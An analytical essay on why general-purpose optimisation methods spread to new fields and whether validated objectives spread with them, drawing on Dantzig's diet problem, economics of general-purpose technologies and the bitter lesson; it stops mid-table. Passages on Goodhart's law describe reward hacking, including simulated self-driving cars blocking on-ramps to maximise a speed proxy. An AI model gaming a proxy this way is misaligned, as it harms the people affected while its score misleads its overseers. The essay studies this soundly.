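# Why general-purpose methods spread to new domains as they grow more powerful, and whether checked objectives go with them

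## Methods, objectives and what it means to validate an objective

A general-purpose method is a procedure that people can use on many kinds of problem with little change. Linear programming, a technique for finding the best plan under a set of limits, is an early example from the computer age. George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised it in 1947 to plan training and supply. He recalled in *Linear Programming* (2002) that by 1952 others were using it to blend gasoline, and commercial uses soon outgrew the military ones. Deep learning (training large neural networks on data) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, which makes actions that led to higher reward more likely) have since spread in much the same way.

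Economists explain the spread of general-purpose methods by the low cost of reusing what already works. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's explanation, which he calls the bitter lesson, is that general methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a domain. A less flattering explanation is the law of the instrument, which holds that people treat problems as suited to the tool they already have.

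The consequences of this spread are more disputed. Each of these methods searches for whatever scores best on some measure, and somebody has to supply a measure for every new use. Some writers expect powerful search to be applied to measures that nobody has checked, while others expect the methods to be used mainly where success is easy to check.

### Search and objective

Most optimisation problems can be written as finding the x in X with the highest f(x), where X is the set of permitted options and f is the objective, the quantity to maximise. Minimising a quantity is the same problem with the sign of f flipped. The optimiser is the procedure that searches for x. It may need f to have a certain mathematical form, but it runs the same way on any function of that form, regardless of why people care about that function.

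In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalled that his first model of air force planning had no objective. It used a large number of ad hoc ground rules set by people in authority. Stating an objective was of little use when planners could not compare all the possible plans. Seventy men, for example, can be assigned to seventy jobs in more than 10¹⁰⁰ ways. In mid-1947 Dantzig replaced the ground rules with a linear objective, a weighted sum of the quantities in the plan. Half a century later he still counted this among his main contributions, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024).

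Replacing ground rules with an explicit objective made the method usable in other fields. A refinery can't use ground rules written for air force supply, but it can use a procedure that accepts any linear objective. The old rules also reflected a good deal of unstated experience, and some of it was probably lost, because an explicit objective includes only what someone thought to write into it.

When George Dantzig presented linear programming at an early meeting, the statistician Harold Hotelling objected that the world is nonlinear. John von Neumann replied on Dantzig's behalf that Dantzig had stated his axioms, and that people should use the method only where an application satisfies them. That is a sound rule for the search procedure, but the axioms concern the form of the problem, and an objective can satisfy all of them and still measure the wrong thing.

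### The diet problem

In an interview recorded in *George Dantzig*, from the operations research society INFORMS, Dantzig said the first two linear programs people solved by hand concerned the logistics of the Berlin airlift and a question about groceries.

The economist George Stigler had posed the grocery question in 1945. A moderately active man weighs 154 pounds. How much of each of 77 foods should he eat to get the recommended amounts of nine nutrients at the lowest cost? Let x₁ to x₇₇ be the amounts of the foods and c₁ to c₇₇ their prices. The objective is to make

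c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c₇₇x₇₇

as small as possible. There are nine conditions, one per nutrient, each of the form a₁x₁ + … + a₇₇x₇₇ ≥ b, where the a's give the nutrient content of each food and b is the recommended amount. No x may be negative.

Stigler knew of no technique for solving this, so he struck out the 62 foods that looked like poor value and worked on the rest by trial and error. He arrived at a diet of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans for $39.93 a year at 1939 prices, but he did not recommend it to anyone. He openly acknowledged that the inputs were weak. Dantzig (1990) recounts in *The Diet Problem* that Stigler asked what one means by an apple, when vitamin C content ranges from 2.0 to 20.8 units per 100 grams depending on the variety.

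Dantzig's search procedure, the simplex method, treats the permitted diets as a many-sided solid in 77 dimensions. Because cost is a weighted sum, the lowest cost always occurs at some corner of the solid. The method starts at one corner, moves along an edge to a cheaper neighbouring corner, and repeats this until no neighbour is cheaper. Dantzig wrote in *Origins of the Simplex Method* that he first rejected the idea because it seemed bound to be inefficient. The method looks for answers at the corners, which are the extreme points of what the conditions allow. Each corner of this solid is a diet of at most nine foods, so we should expect a monotonous diet.

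In the autumn of 1947, Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used Stigler's data to test the method. Nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 man-days to find the true minimum cost, $39.69, which was 24 cents below Stigler's estimate. An IBM 701 computer did the same job in 12 minutes in 1953, and by 2000 an ordinary PC needed less than a second, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000). The time needed to find out whether a person can live on the resulting diet has not fallen comparably.

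In the early 1950s, when Dantzig was at the RAND Corporation, his doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let the computer choose his meals. He used the same method on a new version of the problem, with more than 500 foods and a limit of under 1,500 calories a day. He had no interest in saving money, so he needed a new objective. He reasoned that the trouble with diets is hunger and that he should maximise the feeling of being full. After much thought, he scored each food by its weight minus the weight of its water. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy, because they solved models for other people to follow.

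The first optimal menu was a bit odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, when real vinegar is roughly 95 per cent water, so the program counted every pound of it as a pound of fullness. He ruled that vinegar was not a food and ran the program again. The next menu looked plausible except for 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four of them in a cup of hot water for breakfast and spat out the brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor said none was needed because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three, which he says is how upper bounds on variables entered linear programming.

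The third menu included two pounds of bran. Dantzig's wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital, so they put a limit on bran. The fourth menu was almost the same, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran. Anne then planned a diet for him herself, using some of the better ideas from the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

Dantzig wrote this down some forty years later as a comic story, so the exact quantities deserve less trust than the mechanism, which is quite general. The search worked correctly throughout. Given the entry for vinegar, 500 gallons did score higher than any sensible supper. The faults were in what Dantzig had given the search, first a wrong number in the objective and then a missing limit on salt. (A missing limit has the same effect as a flaw in f, since one can always rewrite a limit as a heavy penalty in the objective.) Each repair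 removed one absurd answer, and the search then found another.

A person who knew about food caught the errors by checking the results. The vinegar error was obvious at a glance. The bouillon error was harder to catch, because Dantzig read that menu, thought it worth trying, and learned otherwise only by tasting it. This makes Fulkerson's remark seem less like a joke. The person who wrote the objective also had to eat the result, an arrangement that most uses of optimisation lack. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, an introduction for students, still advises readers to look over an "optimal" menu before eating it.

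### Proxies, Goodhart's law and validation

Weight without water is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what people want. In machine learning, a loss function is an objective that training reduces, often a measure of the system's prediction errors. A reward is the number that training increases in reinforcement learning. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) treats both as cases of a single objective function, which is the right view for present purposes. A metric is a score that people use to compare or judge finished systems. It also becomes an objective if developers train on it, either directly or by tuning the system until the score improves.

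*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal account of why people find proxies convincing. It defines a function as a proxy for the true goal if the two correlate over the situations encountered under some ordinary way of behaving, called the base policy. Its clearest example is a traffic simulation with a few self-driving cars among many human drivers, where the true goal is short total commuting time and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving. But when the researchers trained the self-driving cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while everyone on the ramps stood still. On the true goal, where all scores are negative and higher is better, ordinary driving scored about −2,280 and the speed-maximising cars about −57,380. Cars trained on commuting time itself scored about −930,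 so the learning procedure could improve traffic when given the right objective.

This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after an observation about monetary policy. In a Reserve Bank of Australia volume that grew out of a 1975 conference in Sydney, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it to steer the economy. Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies the idea to AI benchmarks, arguing that a benchmark score is valid only while it tracks the ability it is supposed to detect, and that tuning a system to the benchmark weakens that link.

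*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for error in the proxy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team on height alone. In the extremal kind, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal kind, the intervention itself breaks the link between them. In the adversarial kind, other agents exploit the measure for their own aims.

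The vinegar failure is close to the regressional kind, because one food among 500 had a wildly wrong entry and the search found it. The bouillon failure is extremal, because leaving salt out of the requirements is harmless only over the range of diets people eat. The doctor was right about most people. A test on ordinary menus would have missed both flaws. On those menus, a spoonful of vinegar throws the fullness score off by only half an ounce.

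*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines how far a measure can diverge from its goal, using the simple model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If G and ξ are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, an option that scores 10 delivers 5 of the goal on average, and one that scores 20 delivers 10. The score overstates how much of the goal is achieved, but raising it still helps. If very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal (ξ has a power-law tail thicker than that of G), the correlation between M and G becomes negative among the top scores, so a higher score there tends to mean less of the goal. The two situations can look alike in a sample of ordinary cases, because the difference lies in the tails.

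Validating an objective means gathering evidence, independently of the optimiser, that a better score brings more of what people want, even at the extreme scores the optimiser will reach. Medicine has something like this in its validated endpoints, which are measurements that trials have tied to outcomes patients care about. The evidence must be independent because the optimiser's own score can't be used to detect faults in the score itself. Because the evidence must also cover extreme scores, validation depends on the strength of the search. Average speed may be a good guide for a planner comparing three timetables for the traffic lights, but a bad one for a learning system that can discover how to exploit the on-ramps. When the optimiser changes, the earlier validation may therefore no longer hold, even if the objective stays the same.

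Maier and colleagues argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can meet this standard in advance. Finding the point where a proxy fails would require a mathematical statement of the true goal, and developers who had one would not need the proxy. The argument is strongest for goals as broad as satisfying human preferences and weaker for narrow goals, where people can often measure the outcome itself afterwards with reasonable effort. Validation also comes in degrees, and an unvalidated objective may still be a good one that nobody has tested.

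### Two claims

Arguments about the spread of powerful methods tend to conflate the claim that capable methods get reused widely with the claim that this reuse makes unvalidated objectives likely.

The second claim is best read as being about the share of uses with an unvalidated objective. When someone carries a powerful method into a new field, the objective it gets there will probably lack validation, and this is more likely the more easily the method transfers. A claim about the number of such uses would be trivial, because almost anything that spreads will produce more bad cases. If a method goes from 100 uses to 10,000 while the unvalidated share falls from 20 per cent to 2 per cent, the number of unvalidated uses still rises from 20 to 200.

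The first claim can be true even if the second is false. People can run an optimiser on any f of the right form, but that reveals little about which objectives they pick. If methods go mainly to fields where success is easy to check, they can spread very far while most of their objectives are validated. Gasoline blending may be an example, since a refinery can test the fuel and get the cost from its own accounts. The second claim would also be false if people routinely tested each new objective before relying on it, or reused objectives that had already been validated elsewhere.

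How much harm an unvalidated objective does is a separate question. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task, are benign, and that designers can typically fix the objective, as Dantzig did with his cap on bouillon. They also prove that, under certain conditions, pursuing a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes leads to catastrophe once the system is capable enough, while random or simple behaviour under the same conditions stays safe. The proof assumes that the objective only approximates what its designer wants. It does not settle whether the spread of general-purpose methods makes unchecked objectives more common, which depends first on why the methods spread.

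## The economic explanation: reuse is cheap and improvement widens the market

Developing a method is usually the expensive part, and applying it a second time costs much less. Economists call this kind of saving an economy of scope. It exists when one producer can make two products for less than two separate producers would spend, or in symbols when

C(y₁, y₂) < C(y₁, 0) + C(0, y₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the quantities of the two products and C is the total cost of making them. The term comes from the economists Panzar and Willig, who wrote *Economies of scope* (1981). The saving often comes from an input that a producer pays for once and can then use in everything it makes.

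### One model, many products

A trained AI model is an input of this kind. Suppose training a model costs F, and adapting it to the i-th use costs aᵢ. If n developers each train their own model, they spend nF plus the adaptation costs. A single developer who trains one model and adapts it n times spends F plus the same adaptation costs, saving (n − 1)F.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by further training a general language model for mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. This training cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million spent on the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. At those prices, ten variants of one base would cost about $9 million, compared with about $63 million for ten models built from scratch. This is a single case, and adaptation can cost much more when developers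 also have to buy training tasks.

At the top of the market, F has grown quickly. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI, in which the cost of the most expensive training run to date rises from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions by July 2026. The figure has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Once a developer has spent that money, any further use is worth pursuing if it brings in more than it costs to adapt the model. AI companies therefore have a strong reason to look for new fields, whether or not anyone in those fields has a good objective ready.

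*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of one language model that can plan holidays and check computer code for errors, with only minor changes between the two tasks. It predicts that the savings will be so large that a few suppliers will dominate the market for the most advanced models.

Reuse saves money only on what the uses have in common, though. Evidence that travellers like a model's holiday plans is very weak evidence that the model can find faults in a program. The cost of validating an objective therefore belongs with the aᵢ, and somebody has to pay it again for each new use. As the shared cost per use falls, checking makes up a larger share of the total and becomes more tempting to cut.

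### How a better technology gains users

Economies of scope explain why a supplier wants more uses. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1992) addresses why the number of users grows. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that has uses in many sectors, keeps improving, and has "innovational complementarities" with its users, meaning that progress in the technology makes the users' own innovation more worthwhile, and vice versa.

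In their model the technology has a quality z and a price w. A sector that buys it also does research of its own, which brings the sector to a technological level T at a cost of C(T). The sector's gross payoff π rises with z and with T, and falls as w rises. The sector chooses the T that leaves it with the most after paying for its research:

V(w, z) = max over T of [π(w, z, T) − C(T)]

For a personal computer maker, z would include the clock speed of the microprocessors it buys, T the effective speed of the finished machine, and C(T) the maker's research spending.

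The complementarity condition, ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0, means that a better technology (higher z) increases how much one more unit of a sector's own progress (T) adds to its payoff (π). A sector does research until another unit of progress would add no more to its payoff than it costs, so when the technology improves, the sectors that use it do more research too.

As a toy example, suppose a sector's payoff is z × T and its research cost is T²/2, ignoring the price. The sector's best choice is then T = z. At z = 1, it nets 0.5. If z doubles and the sector keeps T at 1, it nets 1.5. If it also raises T to 2, it nets 2. The sector gets that last 0.5 only after it has reorganised around the better technology.

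A sector adopts the technology when its payoff, V, is at least zero. V rises with quality, z, and falls with price, w, so more sectors adopt as the technology gets better or cheaper. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that the sectors keep the same ranking by payoff at every price and quality, so they adopt in a fixed order.

As more sectors adopt the technology and become more advanced themselves, they buy more of it, which gives the producer a reason to improve it again. One sector's demand can therefore pay for improvements that benefit others, including sectors that adopt the technology later. The US Defense Department funded such improvements in electronics in the 1950s and 1960s by ordering components far more advanced than anyone could then make, and large private buyers such as IBM and the Bell System had a similar effect.

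Electric motors are one of the paper's two main cases. They provided less than 5 per cent of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and over 80 per cent by 1930. Over this period, electric power became steadily cheaper and the motors improved. Steam engines drove machines through belts and shafts, so factories had to place machines according to their need for power. Besides the savings from cheaper power, small electric motors let owners put each machine where the work required it, and many redesigned the whole factory. This is the second step of the toy case on a large scale.

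The other case is the digital chip. A mechanical clock slows its motion with gears, which can have any size and any number of teeth, so manufacturers can't make one standard gear for general use. A digital clock does this with a chain of identical circuits, each of which halves the speed, and those circuits also work in a computer or a tape unit. Digital logic replaced mechanical parts even though it is often extremely inefficient in the number of steps it takes, because the standard parts became so cheap that the savings outweighed the inefficiency. A kilobit of memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent by about 1990.

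These cases are good evidence that a cheap general technology can displace better-fitted ones. They are weaker evidence about objectives, because the new technology mostly took over jobs that people already knew how to judge. For example, anyone can check a digital clock against another clock. Someone who buys an optimiser also has to supply an objective, and a rise in z improves the search but not the objective. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg add that outsiders often can't easily assess either the technology's quality or a user's own progress.

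### When an adopter can afford the tool and not the check

The numbers below are our own illustration, not Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's. Three sectors would gain 3z, 2z and z from an optimiser of quality z, and each would pay 5 to adapt it. Validating the objective would cost a further 4. Each cell of the table gives a sector's net gain first without validation, then with it.

| Quality z | Sector gaining 3z | Sector gaining 2z | Sector gaining z |
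|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 / −3 | −1 / −5 | −3 / −7 |
| 3 | 4 / 0 | 1 / −3 | −2 / −6 |
| 6 | 13 / 9 | 7 / 3 | 1 / −3 |
| 9 | 22 / 18 | 13 / 9 | 4 / 0 |

Without the check, one sector adopts the tool at z = 2, two at z = 3 and all three at z = 6. At each of these levels, the newest adopter can afford the tool but not the check. That adopter is the sector that gains 2z when z = 3, and the sector that gains z when z = 6.

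The claim that spread makes unvalidated objectives likely is about the share of adopters that skip the check, and in this illustration that share can fall. If every sector that can afford the check pays for it, the unvalidated share goes from one in one to one in two, then one in three, and reaches zero at z = 9. The illustration has only three sectors, so it soon runs out of new adopters. Suppose instead that the supply of smaller uses is endless, and that halving the required payoff always doubles the number of sectors that can meet it. Then four in nine adopters cannot afford the check, however good the optimiser gets. So the economics of reuse can produce a falling share or a constant one, depending on how many low-value uses remain.

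The price of the check may not stay at 4 either. A stronger optimiser reaches more extreme scores, which the validation has to cover, so checking could become more expensive as z rises. But validation is partly research that a sector does for itself, like the T in the model, and adopters will do more validation if better tools make it more worthwhile.

This is a problem only when the adopter does not bear the losses from a bad objective. At z = 3, the sector that gains 2z nets just 1 by adopting without the check. If it expects to lose more than 1 on average from a faulty objective, it does better to stay out. A sector that bears its own losses will therefore adopt unchecked only when it thinks the expected loss is small, which may be a sensible decision. Expected losses don't deter adoption in this way when they fall on others, as in the traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, where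 highway traffic flowed smoothly because other drivers were stuck on the ramps.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model excludes firms that profit from a bad proxy at other people's expense, because it assumes that each sector's payoff moves exactly with the benefit to society. This holds if, for example, the sector is perfectly competitive. The assumption is reasonable for their purpose, which is to isolate the relationship between the technology's producer and its users. The model can therefore help explain why methods spread, but we can't use it to judge whether the objectives they serve are any good.

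### Too little spread, a loose concept and a long delay

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's best-known result seems to count against the idea that powerful methods spread everywhere. They conclude that if producers and users deal with each other only through ordinary sales, there will be "too little, too late" innovation on both sides, and fewer sectors will use the technology than would be best for society. To earn anything from its research, the producer has to charge more than the technology costs to make, which reduces what users gain from their own innovation. If it charges only the cost of production, users have the right incentives but the producer has no reason to improve the technology. Weak innovation on one side then discourages innovation on the other. The proof assumes that the producer gains no more from a small improvement than its users gain in total, which Bresnahan and Trajtenberg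 consider plausible.

I don't think this shortfall counts against the explanation of spread, because it is relative to an ideal, and the set of users still grows whenever z rises or w falls. The ideal also depends on private payoffs tracking social benefit. Where adopters can shift the harm from a bad objective onto others, the ideal number of users would be smaller, and the market could exceed it.

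Economists also disagree about whether "general-purpose technology" is a useful category. The economic historian Alexander Field objected in 2011 that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can have very large effects, while a general one such as the felt-tipped pen has small ones. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend the category against Field in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, but they reject the part of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition that requires each such technology to perform one generic function, such as continuous rotary motion for the steam engine. They argue that early steam engines produced back-and-forth motion, that many narrower technologies also perform a generic function, and that debating the right function for each case is fruitless.

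One definition of a general-purpose technology uses six characteristics, including a wide array of applications, a lack of close substitutes and a crude early form. The felt-tipped pen doesn't qualify because it has plenty of substitutes. The boundary is still blurred under this definition. The electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but people can disagree about when it changed.

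That blurred boundary creates a problem for explaining spread. If we call a technology general-purpose only after it has spread, then saying it spread because it was general-purpose explains nothing. Only the account's threshold avoids this problem, because a technology can fail to reach it. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough for wide use. In the model's terms, z stayed too low or w too high.

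General-purpose technologies can take decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David made the electric dynamo the standard example of this delay. Power stations were selling electricity in the 1880s, but American factories saw the big productivity gains only in the 1920s. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998) presents a formal model of the delay, in which each new general-purpose technology leads firms to invest in other things that work with it. Output grows slowly or even falls until enough of these exist, and then growth picks up. Bekar and colleagues point out that such a slowdown is not inevitable in later models.

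The full benefits of the dynamo took decades to arrive, which is a good reason not to expect quick benefits from any new method. The delay is a weaker objection to the account of why methods spread, because that account already explains it: users have to do research and reorganise before they see much of the gain. Some writers also treat slow diffusion as a safeguard because it leaves time for checks. That argument depends on AI spreading slowly, which is surprisingly hard to establish.

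### AI as a general-purpose technology

According to *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily and co-authors, 2025), an invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth while people adopt it, but the effect fades once everyone has it. A general-purpose technology keeps prompting new inventions, so its effect on growth lasts longer. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI meets the criteria of wide adoption, follow-on innovation and continued improvement. The OECD reached a similar conclusion in 2025 and also warned that productivity gains might not come at once.

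Falling costs are evidence of continued improvement. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for about four hundredths of a cent a question. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of AI is falling 54 times as fast as the cost of electricity did in the century up to 1973.

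In the model, this is a steep fall in w at a fixed z, which should bring in many new users. But science exams and chess games have answers that anyone can mark, so the figures show how fast the price of success is falling only where success is easy to check. The cost of validating an objective could be falling much more slowly.

Follow-on innovation is easy to find. Baily and colleagues count ChatGPT as an example, since it put a conversational interface on models that people had previously used mainly through programming tools. Other examples are coding assistants, robot software and agents that book medical appointments and submit insurance claims. Patents suggest a wide range of uses, concentrated in software, though many inventions are never used. PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology* reports OECD data for 2000 to 2023 in which generative AI patents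 span more than twenty-one areas. Software leads with 32,780, followed by the life and medical sciences with 5,994, business solutions with 5,473 and banking and finance with 1,420.

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Baily and colleagues compare a US Census Bureau survey, in which about 17 per cent of firms used AI in March 2026, with a McKinsey survey from November 2025 that put the figure at 88 per cent. They attribute much of the gap to who answered, since the Census sample represents all US firms, most of them small, while large corporations are heavily represented in McKinsey's. Weighting firms by their number of employees also raises the estimate. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which also uses Census data, 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but those firms accounted for 32 per cent of employment.

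Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9 per cent of the US businesses in data from Ramp, a payments company, paid for an AI product in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a representative sample, and payments don't measure how much anyone used the product.

The Census series is the best guide to the trend, despite a break in it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the measured rate jumped to about 18 per cent, though much of the increase came from the new question. With the new wording, the rate rose from 17.3 per cent that month to 24.6 per cent by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

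Businesses had roughly foreseen this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 per cent of them expected to be using AI within six months. Large firms are well ahead of small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys and found 40.7 per cent among firms with 250 or more employees, against 23.3 per cent among those with fewer than five. Willison also found that on 19 October the Bureau, on White House orders, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its questions, so comparisons with later surveys will need care.

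AI reached a quarter of firms within four years of ChatGPT's release, much faster than electric motors spread, and individuals have taken it up faster still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that close to 53 per cent of the population adopted generative AI within three years, a larger share than the personal computer or the internet had reached at the same stage. But use is often shallow. Baily and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69 per cent of the firms were using AI but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years.

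Quick adoption with small effects looks like the early phase of electrification, when firms attached a motor to their old shafts. We would also see this pattern if AI turned out to be less useful than its buyers hoped, and these surveys can't distinguish the two explanations. The executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Adoption by sector is the most useful detail for judging whether checked objectives spread too. Baily and colleagues find that adoption is particularly high in the information sector, where many people write code and can run it to see whether it works. But use among health care and social assistance businesses also grew faster than average, from 18.1 to 27.6 per cent over the same eleven months, according to figures from Kent Applied. Some of that use is probably for paperwork, which is easier to check than treatment.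 A clinic that drafts letters with AI counts the same in the Census rate as one that uses it to decide which patients to see first.

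## The bitter lesson: general methods win as computing gets cheaper

The economics of reuse does not determine which methods will improve the most. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a reason to expect that general methods will. From 70 years of AI research, he concludes that general methods that exploit computing power are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponential fall in the price of a unit of computing. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, is the best-known part of that trend.

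### Chess, Go, speech and vision

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they took the result badly, objecting that brute force was not a general strategy and that people don't play chess that way. Sutton simplifies the case a little, because Deep Blue judged positions by thousands of features that its engineers had designed with help from grandmasters. But its rivals also used chess knowledge, and none of them could match its speed of about 200 million positions a second.

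Go followed about twenty years later. Researchers had long tried to avoid search by using knowledge of the game, but in Sutton's view, large-scale search and self-play made that effort irrelevant. In self-play, a program plays against itself and learns to estimate who will win from any position. DeepMind provided an unusually direct test. Its AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, started with only the rules and beat that version 100 games to nil. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaZero used much the same procedure to learn chess and the Japanese game shogi.

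In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a chain of unseen states, and estimated the probabilities from recordings. The statistical systems won, and deep learning later did better with even less built-in knowledge of speech. In computer vision, neural networks similarly replaced early methods that looked for edges, simple solid shapes, or distinctive image patches described with hand-made formulas.

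Sutton finds the same sequence in each field. Researchers build their own knowledge into their systems, which helps at first and satisfies them. Progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scale up search or learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computing is added.

### Why built-in knowledge helps early and hinders later

Far more computing becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. Most researchers still work as if their computing were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge to their systems one of the few ways to do better.

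Suppose an expert-built system scores 50 today and gains 2 points with each doubling of computing, while a general learner scores 20 and gains 5. If computing doubles every two years, the expert-built system leads by 53 to 27.5 at the end of a three-year project, so it was the right choice for that project. After ten doublings, or twenty years, both systems score 70, and the general learner leads from then on.

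The argument depends on the difference between gaining 2 and 5 points per doubling. If both systems gained 5, the one with more knowledge would stay ahead forever. So Sutton's argument requires that knowledge slow later improvement as well as raise the starting point. He explains the slowdown partly by how researchers work. Time they spend on one approach is not available for the other, and they get attached to what they have invested in. He also says that human knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make extra computing harder to use. He grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to. This is a historical generalisation, and a field where knowledge and computing work well together would be an exception to it.

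### How cheaper computing opens new fields

A speech recogniser built from phonetics needs more work from phoneticians for every new language, while one that learns needs recordings, transcripts and computing. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes an old joke from the field that the recogniser gets better every time somebody fires a linguist.

This affects how far general methods spread, because expert labour doesn't get cheaper the way computing does. Suppose a new use is worth three years of an expert's salary to whoever serves it. If building a system by hand takes ten expert-years, nobody will build one. If a general learner takes one expert-year plus computing, the use becomes worthwhile once the computing costs less than two years' salary. Each further fall in the price of computing makes less valuable uses worthwhile, as in Bresnahan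 and Trajtenberg's model. As the method improves, adapting it also takes less expert labour.

Experts who are no longer needed to build a system are often the best placed to notice a bad result. Anne Dantzig's knowledge of food contributed nothing to the simplex method, but it helped catch the two pounds of bran in the proposed diet. A team that no longer needs a dietitian to build its diet program may not have one to check the menu, though it could use some of its savings for checking.

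### Twenty years of computer vision papers

Sutton chose his own examples, while Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, looked for the trend across computer vision. They sampled about 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a leading conference in the field. Three language models scored each title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five aspects of the bitter lesson. Scores for favoring learning over hand engineering, and for using methods that improve with more computing, rose over the period, fastest between 2015 and 2020. Scores for favoring search over rules of thumb did not rise in the same way.

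They then compared the scores with citation counts. Among papers from 2015, each extra point on the overall 50-point scale was associated with about 15 per cent more citations. The overall score accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) among those papers, at most 5 per cent among papers from any earlier year, and almost none among papers from 2021.

This is decent evidence that computer vision moved in the direction Sutton describes, but much weaker evidence that the move was right, since citations partly reflect fashion. No human experts checked the scores, and the three models' scores barely agreed on one of the five aspects, whether a paper favours fundamental principles. The result for search is also hard to interpret, because the scoring instructions counted gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as a kind of search. Nearly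 every deep learning paper relies on gradient descent, but few abstracts would mention it.

### Protein structure prediction

Researchers who predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence agree on how to measure accuracy, so their field allows a closer look. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 achieved the breakthrough in 2020 with a heavily engineered neural network. It compares the protein with its evolutionary relatives and keeps a record for each pair of amino acids. It updates each record using the other two pairs in a triangle, because the distances among three points constrain one another.

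Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, tested how much of this design a model needs. They removed all three components and used standard transformer blocks, which are general-purpose and also used in language models. SimpleFold learns to move randomly placed atoms into a folded protein, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. Some earlier networks also had built-in geometry so that they would treat a rotated protein as the same protein. SimpleFold learns this from randomly rotated examples.

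The table gives average TM-scores on two standard tests, and CASP14 is the harder one. A TM-score measures how well a protein's predicted overall shape matches its actual shape, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Model | Approach | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | Engineered, uses evolutionary relatives | 0.863 | 0.845 |
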